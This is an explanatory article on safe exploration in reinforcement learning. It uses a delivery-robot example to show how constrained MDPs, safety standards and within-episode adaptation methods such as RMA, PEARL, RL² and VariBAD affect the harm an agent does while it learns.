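# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning: does adapting within an episode reduce hazardous actions?

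## What safe exploration means and when an agent adapts

Safe exploration is the problem of letting a reinforcement learning agent learn by trial and error without doing unacceptable harm in the process. The agent is a program that improves its behaviour from the results of its own actions instead of from a list of correct answers. Agents often learn in simulators, where mistakes do no harm. The problem becomes serious when an agent learns in the real world, because it must act before it knows which actions are dangerous.

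For example, a small delivery robot has to carry cups from the door of a room to a table on the far side. The room contains several low glass obstacles that the robot's camera can't detect, so the robot finds them only by touching them. The state is the robot's position and heading. An action is one move: forward, left, right or stop. After each action the robot receives a reward, a number that is high when it delivers a cup and slightly negative when it wastes time. Its policy is the rule that turns states into actions, or into probabilities of actions. Learning means changing the policy to increase the total reward, called the return. An episode is one run from the door that ends at the table or after 100 steps, and someone then carries the robot back to the door. The task is the room, including its layout, floor and rewards, so a room with the glass in other places is a different task.

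### Why learning by trial can do harm

Suppose the robot has found a clear route along the wall. A path across the middle might be faster, but the robot has to try it to find out. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes exploration as taking actions that seem less than ideal given what the agent knows, but that teach it about its environment. An agent that never explores keeps using the first acceptable route it finds.

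Common exploration methods take no account of danger. An epsilon-greedy agent picks a random action some small fraction of the time, and an R-max agent treats whatever it has not tried as promising. In a video game the worst result is a lost life, but a robot helicopter that explores this way may fly into the ground. Amodei and colleagues also warn that more sophisticated exploration could do more harm than random moves, because an agent that follows a bad plan consistently for many steps gets further into trouble. Random moves might make the delivery robot brush against a glass edge, whereas a deliberate crossing takes it into the middle of them. A little prior knowledge is often enough to avoid such dangers. The same paper gives the example of someone who wants to learn about tigers, who needs to know very little about them to see that buying a book is safer than buying a tiger.

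Research on safe exploration predates current deep learning systems. In *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2012) asked how an agent entering a dangerous environment could avoid damaging itself or anything else, and tested their method on car parking, pole balancing, helicopter hovering and a business management problem. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* later listed safe exploration as one of five practical research problems about accidents. Its running example is an office cleaning robot that should experiment with ways of mopping but never try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Such a robot could cause harm through what it does not yet know, even if its designers specified its objective correctly. Engineers usually handled this by hand-coding overrides, such as a rule that makes a helicopter climb whenever it gets too near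 the ground, which works as long as they can list the dangers beforehand.

The 2016 paper also proposed a set of test environments with varied pitfalls. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) partly provided one, with simulated robots that have to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes in cluttered spaces. The announcement gives the example of a factory robot arm that moves at random early in training and could hit a person nearby. A barrier would prevent this, but an agent that works under a wide range of conditions cannot always be fenced off.

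An agent with a faithful simulator can make its mistakes there, and Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) say in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* that safe exploration is then unnecessary. They add that robotics and autonomous driving rarely have such a simulator. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) write in *Who Improves the Robot?* that on physical robots, resets are expensive, hardware breaks and some outcomes cannot be reversed. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) report safe exploration on real robotic hardware as well as in simulation, but they still call the problem a fundamental challenge that limits deployment.

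### Constrained Markov decision processes

Most of this research uses one mathematical model, the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. "Constrained" means that the model keeps a second number beside the reward: a cost, which records harm. For the delivery robot the cost is 1 at each step in which it touches glass and 0 otherwise. A designer chooses a budget $d$, the total cost allowed per episode, and the agent looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

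$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\Big]\le d .$$

Here $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and cost at step $t$, $T$ is the last step, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over episodes the policy could produce. Some versions give later steps less weight.

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that accompanied Safety Gym, Ray, Achiam and Amodei give two reasons not to handle safety by subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward. First, nobody can work out before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent acts unsafely, and if it is too large, the agent may not learn anything. Second, a fixed penalty does not keep the agent safe while it is still learning. Critics of the constrained approach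 reply that designers can get a cost function wrong just as they can get a reward wrong, so the approach does not remove the difficulty. Ray and colleagues accept that someone must still specify the cost, but answer that it could be learned from human data. They conjecture that a rule such as "do not physically strike a human" will carry over from one job to another better than a reward function does.

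For example, suppose the robot's CMDP has two routes and an expected-cost budget of 0.2. The wall route has a return of 6, and the robot never touches anything on it. The shortcut has a return of 10, but the robot touches glass once in half of the runs that use it, so its expected cost is 0.5. If the robot takes the shortcut with probability $p$, its expected return is $6+4p$ and its expected cost is $0.5p$. The best policy within the budget therefore takes the shortcut in 40 percent of episodes and has an expected return of 7.6.

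Algorithms usually find such a policy with a Lagrange multiplier, written $\lambda$, which acts as an adjustable price on cost. They solve

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\; J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big).$$

With a penalty of $\lambda$ per contact, the shortcut is worth $10-0.5\lambda$ and the wall route is worth 6. The shortcut is therefore better until the penalty reaches 8, where the routes tie, and the wall route is better after that. The tie allows a mixture of the two routes that uses the whole contact budget. The penalty doesn't have to be set to 8 in advance, because the algorithm raises it while measured contacts are over budget and lowers it, never below zero, while they are under. OpenAI gave the example of a self-driving car that pays a fine for each collision. The designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and the fine goes up until the car meets it.

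The method is popular largely because standard learning algorithms can use it with little change. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) point out in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that expected cost is a sum over steps, just like expected return, so an algorithm can maximize the reward minus the weighted cost as if it were an ordinary reward.

Ray and colleagues compared several algorithms on 18 Safety Gym environments, using PPO, a widely used unconstrained algorithm, as the reference. Adding a Lagrange multiplier to PPO reduced the cost in excess of the budget to about 3 percent of the unconstrained level, but it also reduced the return to 24 percent. Constrained Policy Optimization, which recalculates its penalty at every update, kept 78 percent of the return but left 59 percent of the excess cost.

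### Three standards of safety

Taking the shortcut in 40 percent of episodes is the best possible solution to the robot's CMDP, but the robot hits glass about once every five episodes. Researchers use at least three standards of safety, and whether this behavior counts as safe depends on the standard.

The expected-cost standard, which is built into the CMDP, requires the average cost over episodes to stay within the budget. The every-step standard allows no unsafe state at any step of any episode. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023) argue in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* that many real requirements have this second form. For example, a robot holding a glass may let go only when the glass is on a stable surface, and a low average rate of drops would not meet that requirement.

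Both of those standards can apply to a finished policy alone, but the throughout-learning standard also covers every policy the agent uses before that one. A second robot might start with random moves, average three contacts an episode for 200 episodes, and then settle permanently on the wall route. Its final policy would be faultless, but it would have hit the glass 600 times while learning. For Yang and colleagues, the essential difference between safe exploration and safe reinforcement learning in general is that safe exploration requires the intermediate policies to be safe too.

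| Standard | Condition | Robot that takes the shortcut in 40% of episodes from the start | Robot with 600 contacts, then the wall route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | $J_c(\pi)\le d$ | Passes | Final policy passes |
| Every step | $c_t=0$ at every step | Fails | Final policy passes |
| Throughout learning | One of the conditions above holds for every policy $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_N$ used | Passes with the expected-cost condition, fails with the every-step condition | Fails with either |

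As the bottom row suggests, "safe throughout learning" means different things in different papers. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) requires $J_c(\pi_n)\le d$ in every episode $n$, which permits some harm as long as the expected amount stays within the budget $d$. Zhao and colleagues require every intermediate policy to satisfy a hard limit at every step.

Other standards fall in between. One of the seven formulations that Wachi and colleagues set out caps the probability that an episode contains any unsafe state. That probability cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so the delivery robot's budget of 0.2 guarantees that, on average, at most one episode in five includes a contact. A budget of 1 or more gives no such guarantee, since no probability exceeds 1. Ray and colleagues set a budget of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode, which a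 policy can meet even if it hits something in every episode.

The same paper recommends judging algorithms by the cost rate, the average cost per step over the whole of training, so that harm done early in training still counts. The target rate was 0.025. Training for the two simpler robots lasted 10 million steps, so a run that met the target exactly would still contain 250,000 unsafe steps. Such a target is harmless in a simulator and makes algorithms easy to compare, but meeting it would fall far short of what "safe" means around people. Ray and colleagues acknowledge another weakness of the measure, which is that a run whose cost varies widely can have the same rate as a steady one.

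Stricter safety standards require the agent to start with more, such as knowledge of its environment or a safe policy. Yang and colleagues argue that safety throughout learning is almost impossible if the agent knows nothing about its environment, because it can discover that a move is unsafe only by making it. In their setting, the run also can't be halted just before something goes wrong. Wendl and colleagues start from a policy that is already safe, though mediocre. In their survey, Zhao and colleagues find that methods that stay safe during training generally explore less of the environment than methods that guarantee safety only at the end.

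### The times at which an agent can change

None of these standards specifies when the agent must respond to what it finds. If the delivery robot touches glass at step 12 of an episode, it may avoid that part of the room from step 13 on, which is within-episode adaptation. Or it may carry on as before, return to the door at the end, and take another route on the next run in the same room, which is cross-episode adaptation. In the slowest case, the contact goes into a large store of data from thousands of runs, perhaps in many rooms, which a training procedure later uses to adjust the weights, the numbers inside the neural network that determine the robot's behaviour. Until then, the contact doesn't affect what the robot does in the current run or the many runs after it.

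An agent adapts within an episode when its behaviour depends on earlier steps, so that what happened at step 12 can change what it does at step 40. This requires memory, such as a map, a record of past steps or a belief (a set of probabilities over the tasks it might be in). A robot that steers around whatever its obstacle sensor detects is only reacting, because the same reading would produce the same turn at any other moment.

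In the original Safety Gym experiments, agents could adapt only through weight updates during training. They were feedforward networks, which choose each action from the current sensor readings and retain nothing from earlier steps, so they could not adapt within an episode. The layout also changed at the start of each episode, so agents could not retry the same one. For the simpler robots, each update used a batch of 30,000 steps, or thirty episodes. The published scores therefore describe how safely agents learn through these slow updates. They are not evidence for or against faster adaptation, although Ray and colleagues considered memory-based methods promising because standard methods that store no experience must keep having accidents to learn from them.

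Many systems change at more than one of these times. SOOPER, a method from Wendl and colleagues, refits its model of the environment on the data from all episodes so far and then deploys a new policy, which is cross-episode adaptation. During an episode, it also keeps a running total of cost and switches to the known safe policy once that total plus a pessimistic forecast of future cost reaches the budget. This switch depends on earlier events in the same episode, so it is a modest kind of within-episode adaptation, even though the model of the environment stays fixed until the episode ends.

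An agent could in principle update its weights after every step of an episode, and a network with fixed weights can still behave differently as its input history grows. It is often more useful to ask whether a change lasts after the environment resets. Zhou and colleagues use this question to separate the lowest of their six levels of self-improving robots from the five above it. Robots that adjust only within a run stay at the lowest level, and a change counts as inherited only if it lasts beyond the episode in which the robot made it.

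### The debate over episode boundaries

The distinction between the two faster kinds of adaptation closely resembles one from an online discussion in 2019 and 2020, in which the AI safety researchers Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah tried to agree on what safe exploration is about. Hubinger had written about exploration that a network learns for itself, as opposed to exploration by a fixed rule. Shah replied that the argument conflated two kinds of exploration. In across-episode exploration, a training algorithm written by people sends the agent to different parts of the environment over many runs to find where the reward is. In within-episode exploration, the policy itself gathers information during one run to work out which environment it is in, then adapts its behavior for the rest of that run. Shah's example of within-episode exploration was OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game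 Dota. Its training varied the health of a powerful monster from game to game, and the system began going to check the monster's health.

Exploration in this sense means gathering information, and adaptation means using it. The two distinctions are therefore not identical, but both have the reset as their boundary.

Using Shah's terms, Hubinger argued that ordinary training already rewards within-episode exploration, since information gained early in a run can earn reward later in that run. Across-episode exploration has no such benefit for the current run, so designers have to add it, for example as random noise or a novelty bonus, and this can hurt performance in the current episode. Hubinger proposed that safe exploration research is really about making that addition less damaging. The usual description, preventing accidental mistakes, seemed to Hubinger to have no clear meaning from the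 agent's point of view. Shah thought it made good sense from the engineer's point of view, as when a company wants to train a self-driving car without a single collision. Shah asked for a case that would fit one description and not the other, but Hubinger did not have one.

Alex Ray, who had worked on Safety Gym, tentatively predicted that episode boundaries would prove "weak and permeable" and probably become obsolete, since people learn without them. The two kinds of exploration would then merge, and Ray thought "safe exploration" would be a fair name for the result. Ray also joked that current methods learn not to run into a wall by running into it millions of times, and thought that, for now, almost any improvement in learning from fewer trials probably also improved safety.

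Hubinger largely agreed and conceded having perhaps overstated the distinction. Shah thought part of it still held, because even for a robot that nobody ever carries back to the door, it would matter whether the training process rewards exploration or the designers impose it from outside. Hubinger still worried about rewarded exploration, because an agent that explores to serve its current goal has no reason to look for evidence that the goal is wrong.

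## Why adapting early should reduce harm

An agent that meets a hazard and changes course at once should do less damage than one that carries on until the reset. This is the basic case for adapting within an episode, and it depends on four premises:

1. Evidence about the hazard arrives before most of the harm.
2. The evidence identifies the hazard, so that it separates dangerous actions from safe ones.
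3. The agent reads the evidence correctly.
4. The agent then acts to avoid harm.

### Two lanes and three parts of harm

Suppose the delivery robot must travel along a corridor with two lanes. One lane is full of the same invisible glass, and each lane is equally likely to be the hazardous one. An episode has 10 steps, and each step in the hazardous lane counts as 1 unit of harm. The robot starts in a random lane and can change lanes between steps.

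A robot that updates only after the episode stays in the lane where it started. It incurs a cost of 10 half the time and 0 otherwise, so its expected cost in the first episode is 5. A robot that leaves the lane after its first cost incurs at most 1, and its expected cost is 0.5.

To see where the difference comes from, let $e$ be the step at which the first evidence arrives and $a$ the last step before the robot's behaviour changes. The total harm in an episode of $T$ steps then has three parts:

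$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t=\underbrace{\sum_{t\le e} c_t}_{\text{before any evidence}}+\underbrace{\sum_{e<t\le a} c_t}_{\text{before behaviour changes}}+\underbrace{\sum_{t>a} c_t}_{\text{afterwards}}$$

The contact that supplies the evidence belongs to the first part, because the robot can't respond to it until it has happened.

| Robot | Before any evidence | Between evidence and changed behaviour | Afterwards | Expected total |
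|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updates after the episode | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 5 |
| Leaves after three contacts | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Leaves after one contact | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Leaves after one contact, but later drifts back for two steps | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |

Faster adaptation directly shortens only the middle part, but that part accounts for 90 percent of the slowest robot's harm here, so adapting faster is very valuable.

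The benefit also depends on how often the task changes. If the glass stays in the same lane for 100 episodes, the slow robot incurs a penalty of 5 in the first episode and none after that, so adapting faster reduces the total penalty by 4.5. If someone puts the glass in a random lane before every episode, what the robot learned in the previous episode doesn't help, and the expected total penalty is 500 for the slow robot and 50 for the fast one.

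### The delay between evidence and response

The argument is especially clear in research on walking robots. In *RMA* (Rapid Motor Adaptation), Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) argue that a four-legged robot has to adapt within fractions of a second. An earlier method needed four to eight minutes of walking data from each new setting. On rocky ground, a robot that had not yet adapted would keep falling while it collected that data, and could be badly damaged.

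Their system has two networks, both trained entirely in simulation. The first chooses leg movements based on the robot's current state and eight numbers that summarize conditions such as friction and load. Only a simulator can supply these numbers directly, so on the real robot a second network estimates them from the last half second of states and actions. It can do this because a leg on a slippery floor does not move quite as commanded. It updates the estimate about ten times a second, while the weights of both networks stay fixed. In one trial on an oily plastic sheet, the estimate shifted when the robot began to slip, and the robot regained its gait. It crossed the sheet in 90 percent of runs. A slip usually comes before a fall, so in this setting the evidence arrives before most of the harm.

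In simulated tests, where conditions changed about once a second on average, the full system succeeded 73.5 percent of the time, compared with 52.1 percent without the second network. That comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of adaptation, because the first network had learned to rely on the second network's estimates. A policy trained without them from the start succeeded 62.4 percent of the time, so a fairer figure for the gain is about 11 percentage points. A slower method, which needed 40,000 samples to adapt, succeeded only 41.7 percent of the time, which suggests that adapting slowly can be worse than not adapting when conditions keep changing.

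Success in these tests is an imperfect measure of safety. With heavy loads, the real robot without its adaptation network rarely fell but did not move forward either, so it failed the task without doing harm.

Nagabandi, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Adapt in Dynamic, Real-World Environments Through Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, had already argued for adapting from the last few time steps, because a part can break or the ground can change at any step. Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent on many tasks so that it adapts quickly to a new one, and earlier methods had usually adapted from whole episodes. Their small legged robot adjusted to the loss of a leg while running. However, its training rewarded accurate predictions of the next few steps, not the avoidance of damage, so the result is stronger evidence that fast adaptation is possible than that it is safe.

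The same reasoning applies to systems already in use. Engineers often deal with a changed environment by collecting new data and retraining the agent offline. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) points out that this can be dangerous because the old agent must keep operating in the new conditions while they collect the data.

*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) treats the agent's delay in adjusting to change as a safety constraint. The method forecasts how much conditions will shift over a short period and compares the forecast with the size of shift the agent has safely recovered from before. If the forecast is larger, the method penalizes risky actions more heavily during learning and restricts which actions the agent may take. In a simulated highway-merging task,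 the share of unsafe steps in the 1,000 steps after a change fell from 6.9% to 4.4%.

This result is limited support for fast adaptation. The method makes the agent more careful when it is likely to adapt too slowly, and Tomashevskiy says speed is not itself the goal. Traffic conditions also changed with probability one half at every step, so each 1,000-step window contained about 500 further changes. The unprotected agent's rate was almost the same, at 0.070, between 3,000 and 5,000 steps after a change. The figures therefore show less unsafe behaviour overall, but they can't isolate recovery from a single change. They also come from one driving environment, and the study did not fully analyse how well the agent still performed its task.

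### Harm before any evidence

Now suppose that the first contact with glass destroys the robot. Both robots then face a 50 percent chance of destruction, because their first evidence of glass is the contact that destroys them. The problem is milder if the glass damages the wheels at every step but the sensors don't detect it until the eighth. Leaving as soon as they detect it then reduces the expected cost only from 5 to 4.

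Earlier evidence helps in both cases. Suppose the robot passes a sign before it reaches the lanes, and the sign points to the safe lane 80 percent of the time. A robot that remembers the sign and follows it reduces the risk of disaster from 50 to 20 percent, but it must already know what the sign means. If the robot can safely inspect a lane before entering, the risk falls to zero. Inspection serves the same purpose as the tiger book in Amodei and colleagues' example. The robot still adapts within the episode, but the benefit comes from learning about the glass without touching it.

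The robot's chance of getting through safely depends on whether it has read the sign, even though it stands in the same place either way. In *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, Li, Tang and Azizan (2026) make the more general point that a state's safety depends on the agent's belief about its task as well as on its physical situation.

An experiment on highway merging shows how much harm can occur before an agent adapts. In *Improved Robustness and Safety for Pre-Adaptation of Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested PEARL, a method that keeps its initial guess about the task for a whole episode before revising it. Its simulated car crashed in 27.48 percent of runs before it had any experience of the new traffic conditions, but in only 0.86 percent after one episode. This cross-episode adaptation worked very well, but it could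 not prevent crashes on the first attempt. When Wen and colleagues also trained the starting policy to perform well before adapting, the initial crash rate fell to about 0.04 percent, with almost all of that improvement coming from preparation before the task began.

An agent that lacks evidence can also be careful until some arrives. *Act as You Learn* (2024) proposes that an agent should avoid risk while it is unfamiliar with part of its environment, gather data, and only then take riskier actions that may bring more reward. In *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014), caution results from planning that takes into account how the agent's beliefs will change. The agent explored more conservatively when it did not know how similar its tasks were. If every task were different and unknown options lost reward on average, the best plan would be to skip them all, since nothing the agent learned would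 help it later. Such caution can reduce harm before any evidence arrives, but only if the agent has a safe alternative, such as staying out of the corridor.

Whether the first part of the harm matters also depends on the safety standard. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that adapt with fixed weights by reading their own history. Because such agents explore after deployment, the paper applies the expected-cost standard to every test episode, including the first. With a budget of 1 and the original, non-fatal glass, the robot that leaves after one contact meets this standard from the start. The slow robot exceeds the budget in the first episode, even though it never touches glass again.

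### Harm that continues after the evidence

A signal that something is wrong does not always show which action caused it. Suppose a loose wheel jolts the robot on its first step, whichever lane it is in, and the robot responds by changing lanes. It spends one step on the glass if it started there, and the remaining nine steps on the glass if it started in the safe lane. On average, it spends five steps on the glass, the same as if it had never changed lanes.

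Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, describe a harder version, in which every available action in a chain of states leads to the next state and the last state is a disaster. An agent that attributes the disaster to its final action learns nothing useful, because the mistake was the action that led into the chain, perhaps many steps earlier. A car that enters a bend too fast is in a similar position.

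Shperberg and colleagues base their own method on the idea that a child who touches a hot stove learns never to do it again. The method stores each catastrophic state-action pair in a table and forbids the agent to repeat it. Several agents can share the table, so each is protected from repeating the others' mistakes. The method requires the agent to learn at once which action was catastrophic, which Shperberg and colleagues call a strong assumption. They suggest that a simulator or human accident investigators could sometimes identify the action, though an investigation may well finish long after the episode does. They also note that some dangerous events are so rare that they may never recur, in which case remembering the mistake prevents nothing.

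An agent can still misread evidence that identifies the hazard. Occasional errors do little harm if the agent keeps receiving evidence. If the delivery robot has a one-in-four chance of overlooking each contact, its expected cost rises only from 0.5 to about 0.67, because it can still detect the hazard on the next step. A consistent error does much more harm. If the robot always mistakes glass for harmless gravel, it never leaves the lane, and its expected cost is 5 again.

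In Wen and colleagues' highway experiment, experience didn't reduce crashes for MAML, a method that adapts by adjusting the network's weights. Its crash rate was 19.0 percent before adaptation and 19.7 percent after five episodes' worth of data. The crash rate alone doesn't show whether MAML drew the wrong inferences from the data or failed to turn correct ones into better driving.

An agent may also respond correctly and then forget. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016) reports that deep Q-networks, a standard type of agent, periodically repeat mistakes no matter how bad they are. *Trial without Error* (2017) describes an agent that had mastered the video game Pong, but whose network assigned a catastrophic action a probability that kept moving between one in a billion and three in ten. In a related test, attempts at catastrophic actions became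 less frequent only when the researchers froze the network's weights, which suggests that further training was undoing what the agent had learned.

Faster weight updates could therefore shorten the middle part of the harm but increase the last part. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* treats this kind of forgetting as the main difficulty of learning online. Keeping the weights fixed removes that risk, but the agent still needs a long enough memory. If the delivery robot remembered only its last three steps, it would soon forget the glass and might drive back into it.

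### What the agent does with the evidence

An agent that understands its situation perfectly may still have no reason to avoid harm. Suppose that only the hazardous lane gives reward, and that the robot ignores cost and changes lanes after one unrewarded step. If it starts on the glass, it stays there for all 10 steps, and if it starts in the safe lane, it moves over after one step and spends the other nine on the glass. Learning quickly and correctly where the reward is nearly doubles the expected number of hazardous steps, from 5 for a robot that stays in its first lane to 9.5.

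This problem appears in a less obvious form in work on First-Explore, a meta-reinforcement learning method. In *First-Explore, then Exploit*, Norman and Clune (2023) wanted agents that would accept a loss in early episodes to do better in later ones. They found that existing methods, which train one policy to maximize total reward over a series of episodes, often fail to produce such agents. Early in training, the agent can't yet use what it discovers, so exploring only lowers its score. It learns to stop exploring and so never learns to use discoveries.

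First-Explore avoids this problem by training two policies. The exploit policy tries to get as much reward as possible in the current episode. The explore policy is trained to produce episodes that help the exploit policy get more reward afterwards, however low the reward in those episodes is. In a new task, the agent explores for a fixed number of episodes and exploits for the rest, so it adapts mostly across episodes.

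In one test, the agent moved around a dark grid containing eight hidden objects, each worth between −4 and 2. Two thirds of them were traps, and an object was worth −1 on average when the agent first reached it. Because the agent could return to any treasure it found, exploration was worthwhile if it could make more than three return visits. Over ten episodes, First-Explore earned an average of 2.0, while the three other methods earned between −0.2 and 0.2. Two of those methods had learned to hardly move. In a more complex maze, the same two spun on the spot and earned zero in every run.

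If traps stand for harm, the agents that stayed still were the safest in the experiment, and First-Explore did better by walking into traps on purpose. Norman and Clune acknowledge that this is dangerous, because their explore policy does not avoid negative reward and penalizing an unsafe action therefore has little effect on it. Their example is a robot chef that tries a new recipe in someone's home and explores mistakes that endanger people or damage the kitchen. In the corridor, one step in either lane would reveal where the glass is, but such a policy would have no reason to leave the glass afterward.

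Norman and Clune suggest adding a safety penalty so that the explore policy seeks useful information while avoiding risks. They think this could make adaptation safer than standard reinforcement learning, because the agent would start a new task having already learned to avoid potentially dangerous actions. They did not test the idea. Much of the expected safety would come from training before the task, so an experiment would have to separate the effect of that training from the effect of adapting quickly.

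## How an agent works out its task while acting

The delivery robot can get off the glass only if it can work out which lane the glass is in from a few steps of experience. Bayes' rule gives an exact way to do this, but the full calculation is rarely feasible, so practical methods approximate it or do without it. These methods also differ in how soon they use a new observation, which determines whether the agent adapts within an episode or only between episodes.

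### Bayes' rule over tasks

An agent that follows Bayes' rule starts with a belief, which gives a probability for each task it might be in. After each step, it raises the probability of tasks in which the result was likely and lowers the others. In the notation of Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference*, the update is

$$b_{t+1}(w)=\frac{P(r_t,x_{t+1}\mid x_t,a_t,w)\;b_t(w)}{\sum_{w'}P(r_t,x_{t+1}\mid x_t,a_t,w')\;b_t(w')}$$

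Here $b_t(w)$ is the probability at step $t$ that the task is $w$. The term $P(r_t,x_{t+1}\mid x_t,a_t,w)$ is the probability that action $a_t$ in state $x_t$ leads to reward $r_t$ and next state $x_{t+1}$ if the task is $w$. The denominator makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose the sign at the corridor entrance, which is right 80 percent of the time, points to the left lane as the safe one. The robot enters the left lane, where the probability of glass is 0.2. It can't detect glass directly, but a step on glass jolts it 90 percent of the time, and a step on bare floor jolts it 10 percent. On its first step, it senses a jolt.

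| | Glass in left lane | Glass in right lane |
|---|---|---|
| Belief before the step | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Chance of a jolt in the left lane | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Product | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Belief after the step (product divided by 0.26) | 0.69 | 0.31 |

To spend as few steps as possible on glass, the robot should now change lanes. A second jolt in the left lane would raise the probability of glass there to 0.95, while a smooth step would bring it back to 0.2. The choice also depends on the starting belief. If the sign were right 95 percent of the time, the first jolt would have raised the probability only to 0.32, so the robot should stay where it is.

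The loose wheel from the earlier example jolts the robot equally often in both lanes, so the two chances in the table are equal. Bayes' rule then leaves the belief unchanged, and the robot has no reason to switch.

Humplik and colleagues show that the update depends on what happened but not on the policy that chose the actions. The robot could therefore learn from another robot's jolts in the same corridor without being jolted itself.

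### The Bayes-adaptive decision process

Bayes' rule gives the agent a belief but doesn't tell it what to do. The standard model for that is the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, which Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019), in *VariBAD*, use as their starting point. It treats the belief as part of the state:

$$s^+_t=(s_t,b_t)$$

The robot halfway along the left lane with a belief of 0.2 is in a different state from the robot at the same spot with a belief of 0.69, and the best action differs too. An action now has two effects. It moves the robot, and it produces an observation that changes the belief by Bayes' rule. The agent looks for the policy that maximizes

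$$\mathcal{J}^+(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H^+-1}\gamma^t\,R^+(s^+_t,a_t,s^+_{t+1})\Big]$$

where $R^+$ is the reward averaged over the tasks the agent still thinks possible, $\gamma$ gives later steps less weight, and $H^+$ is the number of steps the agent plans for.

A policy that achieves the maximum is called Bayes-optimal. It needs no separate bonus for exploring, because information already has a value in the model. A look at the left lane, for example, is worth the reward that better decisions later bring. That value depends on how much time remains. $H^+$ can cover one episode or several, and an agent planning for ten episodes will accept a larger loss in the first than an agent planning for two.

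Zintgraf and colleagues call this problem "hopelessly intractable" in most interesting cases. The corridor is easy because there are only two tasks, so a single number describes the agent's belief. A room with 20 squares, each of which may or may not contain glass, has $2^{20}$ possible layouts, or about a million. The agent would have to update a probability for each layout at every step and plan for all the ways those probabilities might change.

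### When each method uses new evidence

Suppose the delivery robot touches glass at step 12 of its first episode in a new room. The method determines how soon that contact can change the robot's behaviour.

MAML (Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning) waits longest. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, explain that its training on many tasks looks for starting weights $\varphi$ from which a few small corrections are enough to perform well in any of them. In a new task, the agent collects $K$ episodes of data $X$ and then adjusts its weights:

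$$\theta'=\varphi-\alpha\nabla_{\varphi}\mathcal{L}(\varphi,X)$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the negative return, $\alpha$ is the size of the correction, and $\theta'$ is the new set of weights. The contact at step 12 has no effect until all $K$ episodes are over, so the robot may hit the same piece of glass in each one.

PEARL, the method that Wen and colleagues tested on highway merging, updates its estimate of the task only after an episode ends. *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables* (Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that turns recorded steps into a probability distribution over $z$, a short list of numbers that represents the task. The agent draws one value of $z$ at random from this distribution and acts for a whole episode as if it were correct. It then adds the new data, recalculates the distribution and draws again.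 This is called posterior sampling, or Thompson sampling.

Holding on to one guess lets the agent travel all the way to a distant place instead of wavering between several. When Rakelly and colleagues replaced the distribution with a single estimate, the agent could not solve a navigation task with rare rewards. But a delivery robot that guesses wrongly will stay on the glass until the reset. The network could in principle process new data after any step, but in the original evaluation it did so only between episodes.

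At each step, a recurrent agent such as RL² receives the current state together with its last action and reward, and uses them to update a hidden state, a list of numbers that serves as its memory. Its weights stay fixed while it acts. Training maximizes its total return over $K$ episodes in the same task, and the hidden state carries over from one episode to the next. Contact with a hazard at step 12 can therefore change what the agent does at step 13 and in the next episode.

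RL² learns during training to retain information that helps it earn reward, but it has no explicit belief about the task. Hoppmann and Scholz report that experiments found its behaviour Bayes-optimal on simple problems, such as choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts, but they add that nothing guarantees this on broader sets of tasks.

VariBAD adds a belief about the task to the same basic design. A recurrent network outputs a mean and a variance for each number in a short description of the task, and revises them after every step. During training, a second network uses that description to predict the states and rewards of the whole run, including future steps. The description must therefore capture what the agent has learned about places it has not yet visited. The policy receives the state and the belief, including the variances, so it can behave differently when the variances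 are high. As in RL², the weights stay fixed in a new task.

In a grid of 25 squares with a hidden goal, VariBAD's belief changed much as it would under Bayes' rule. The agent predicted no reward in squares it had already searched, and the variances of its belief fell almost to zero when it found the goal. Zintgraf and colleagues also compared VariBAD with RL², PEARL and two methods related to MAML on four simulated running and walking tasks. Only VariBAD and RL² adapted within a single episode, while PEARL began to do well in the third episode.

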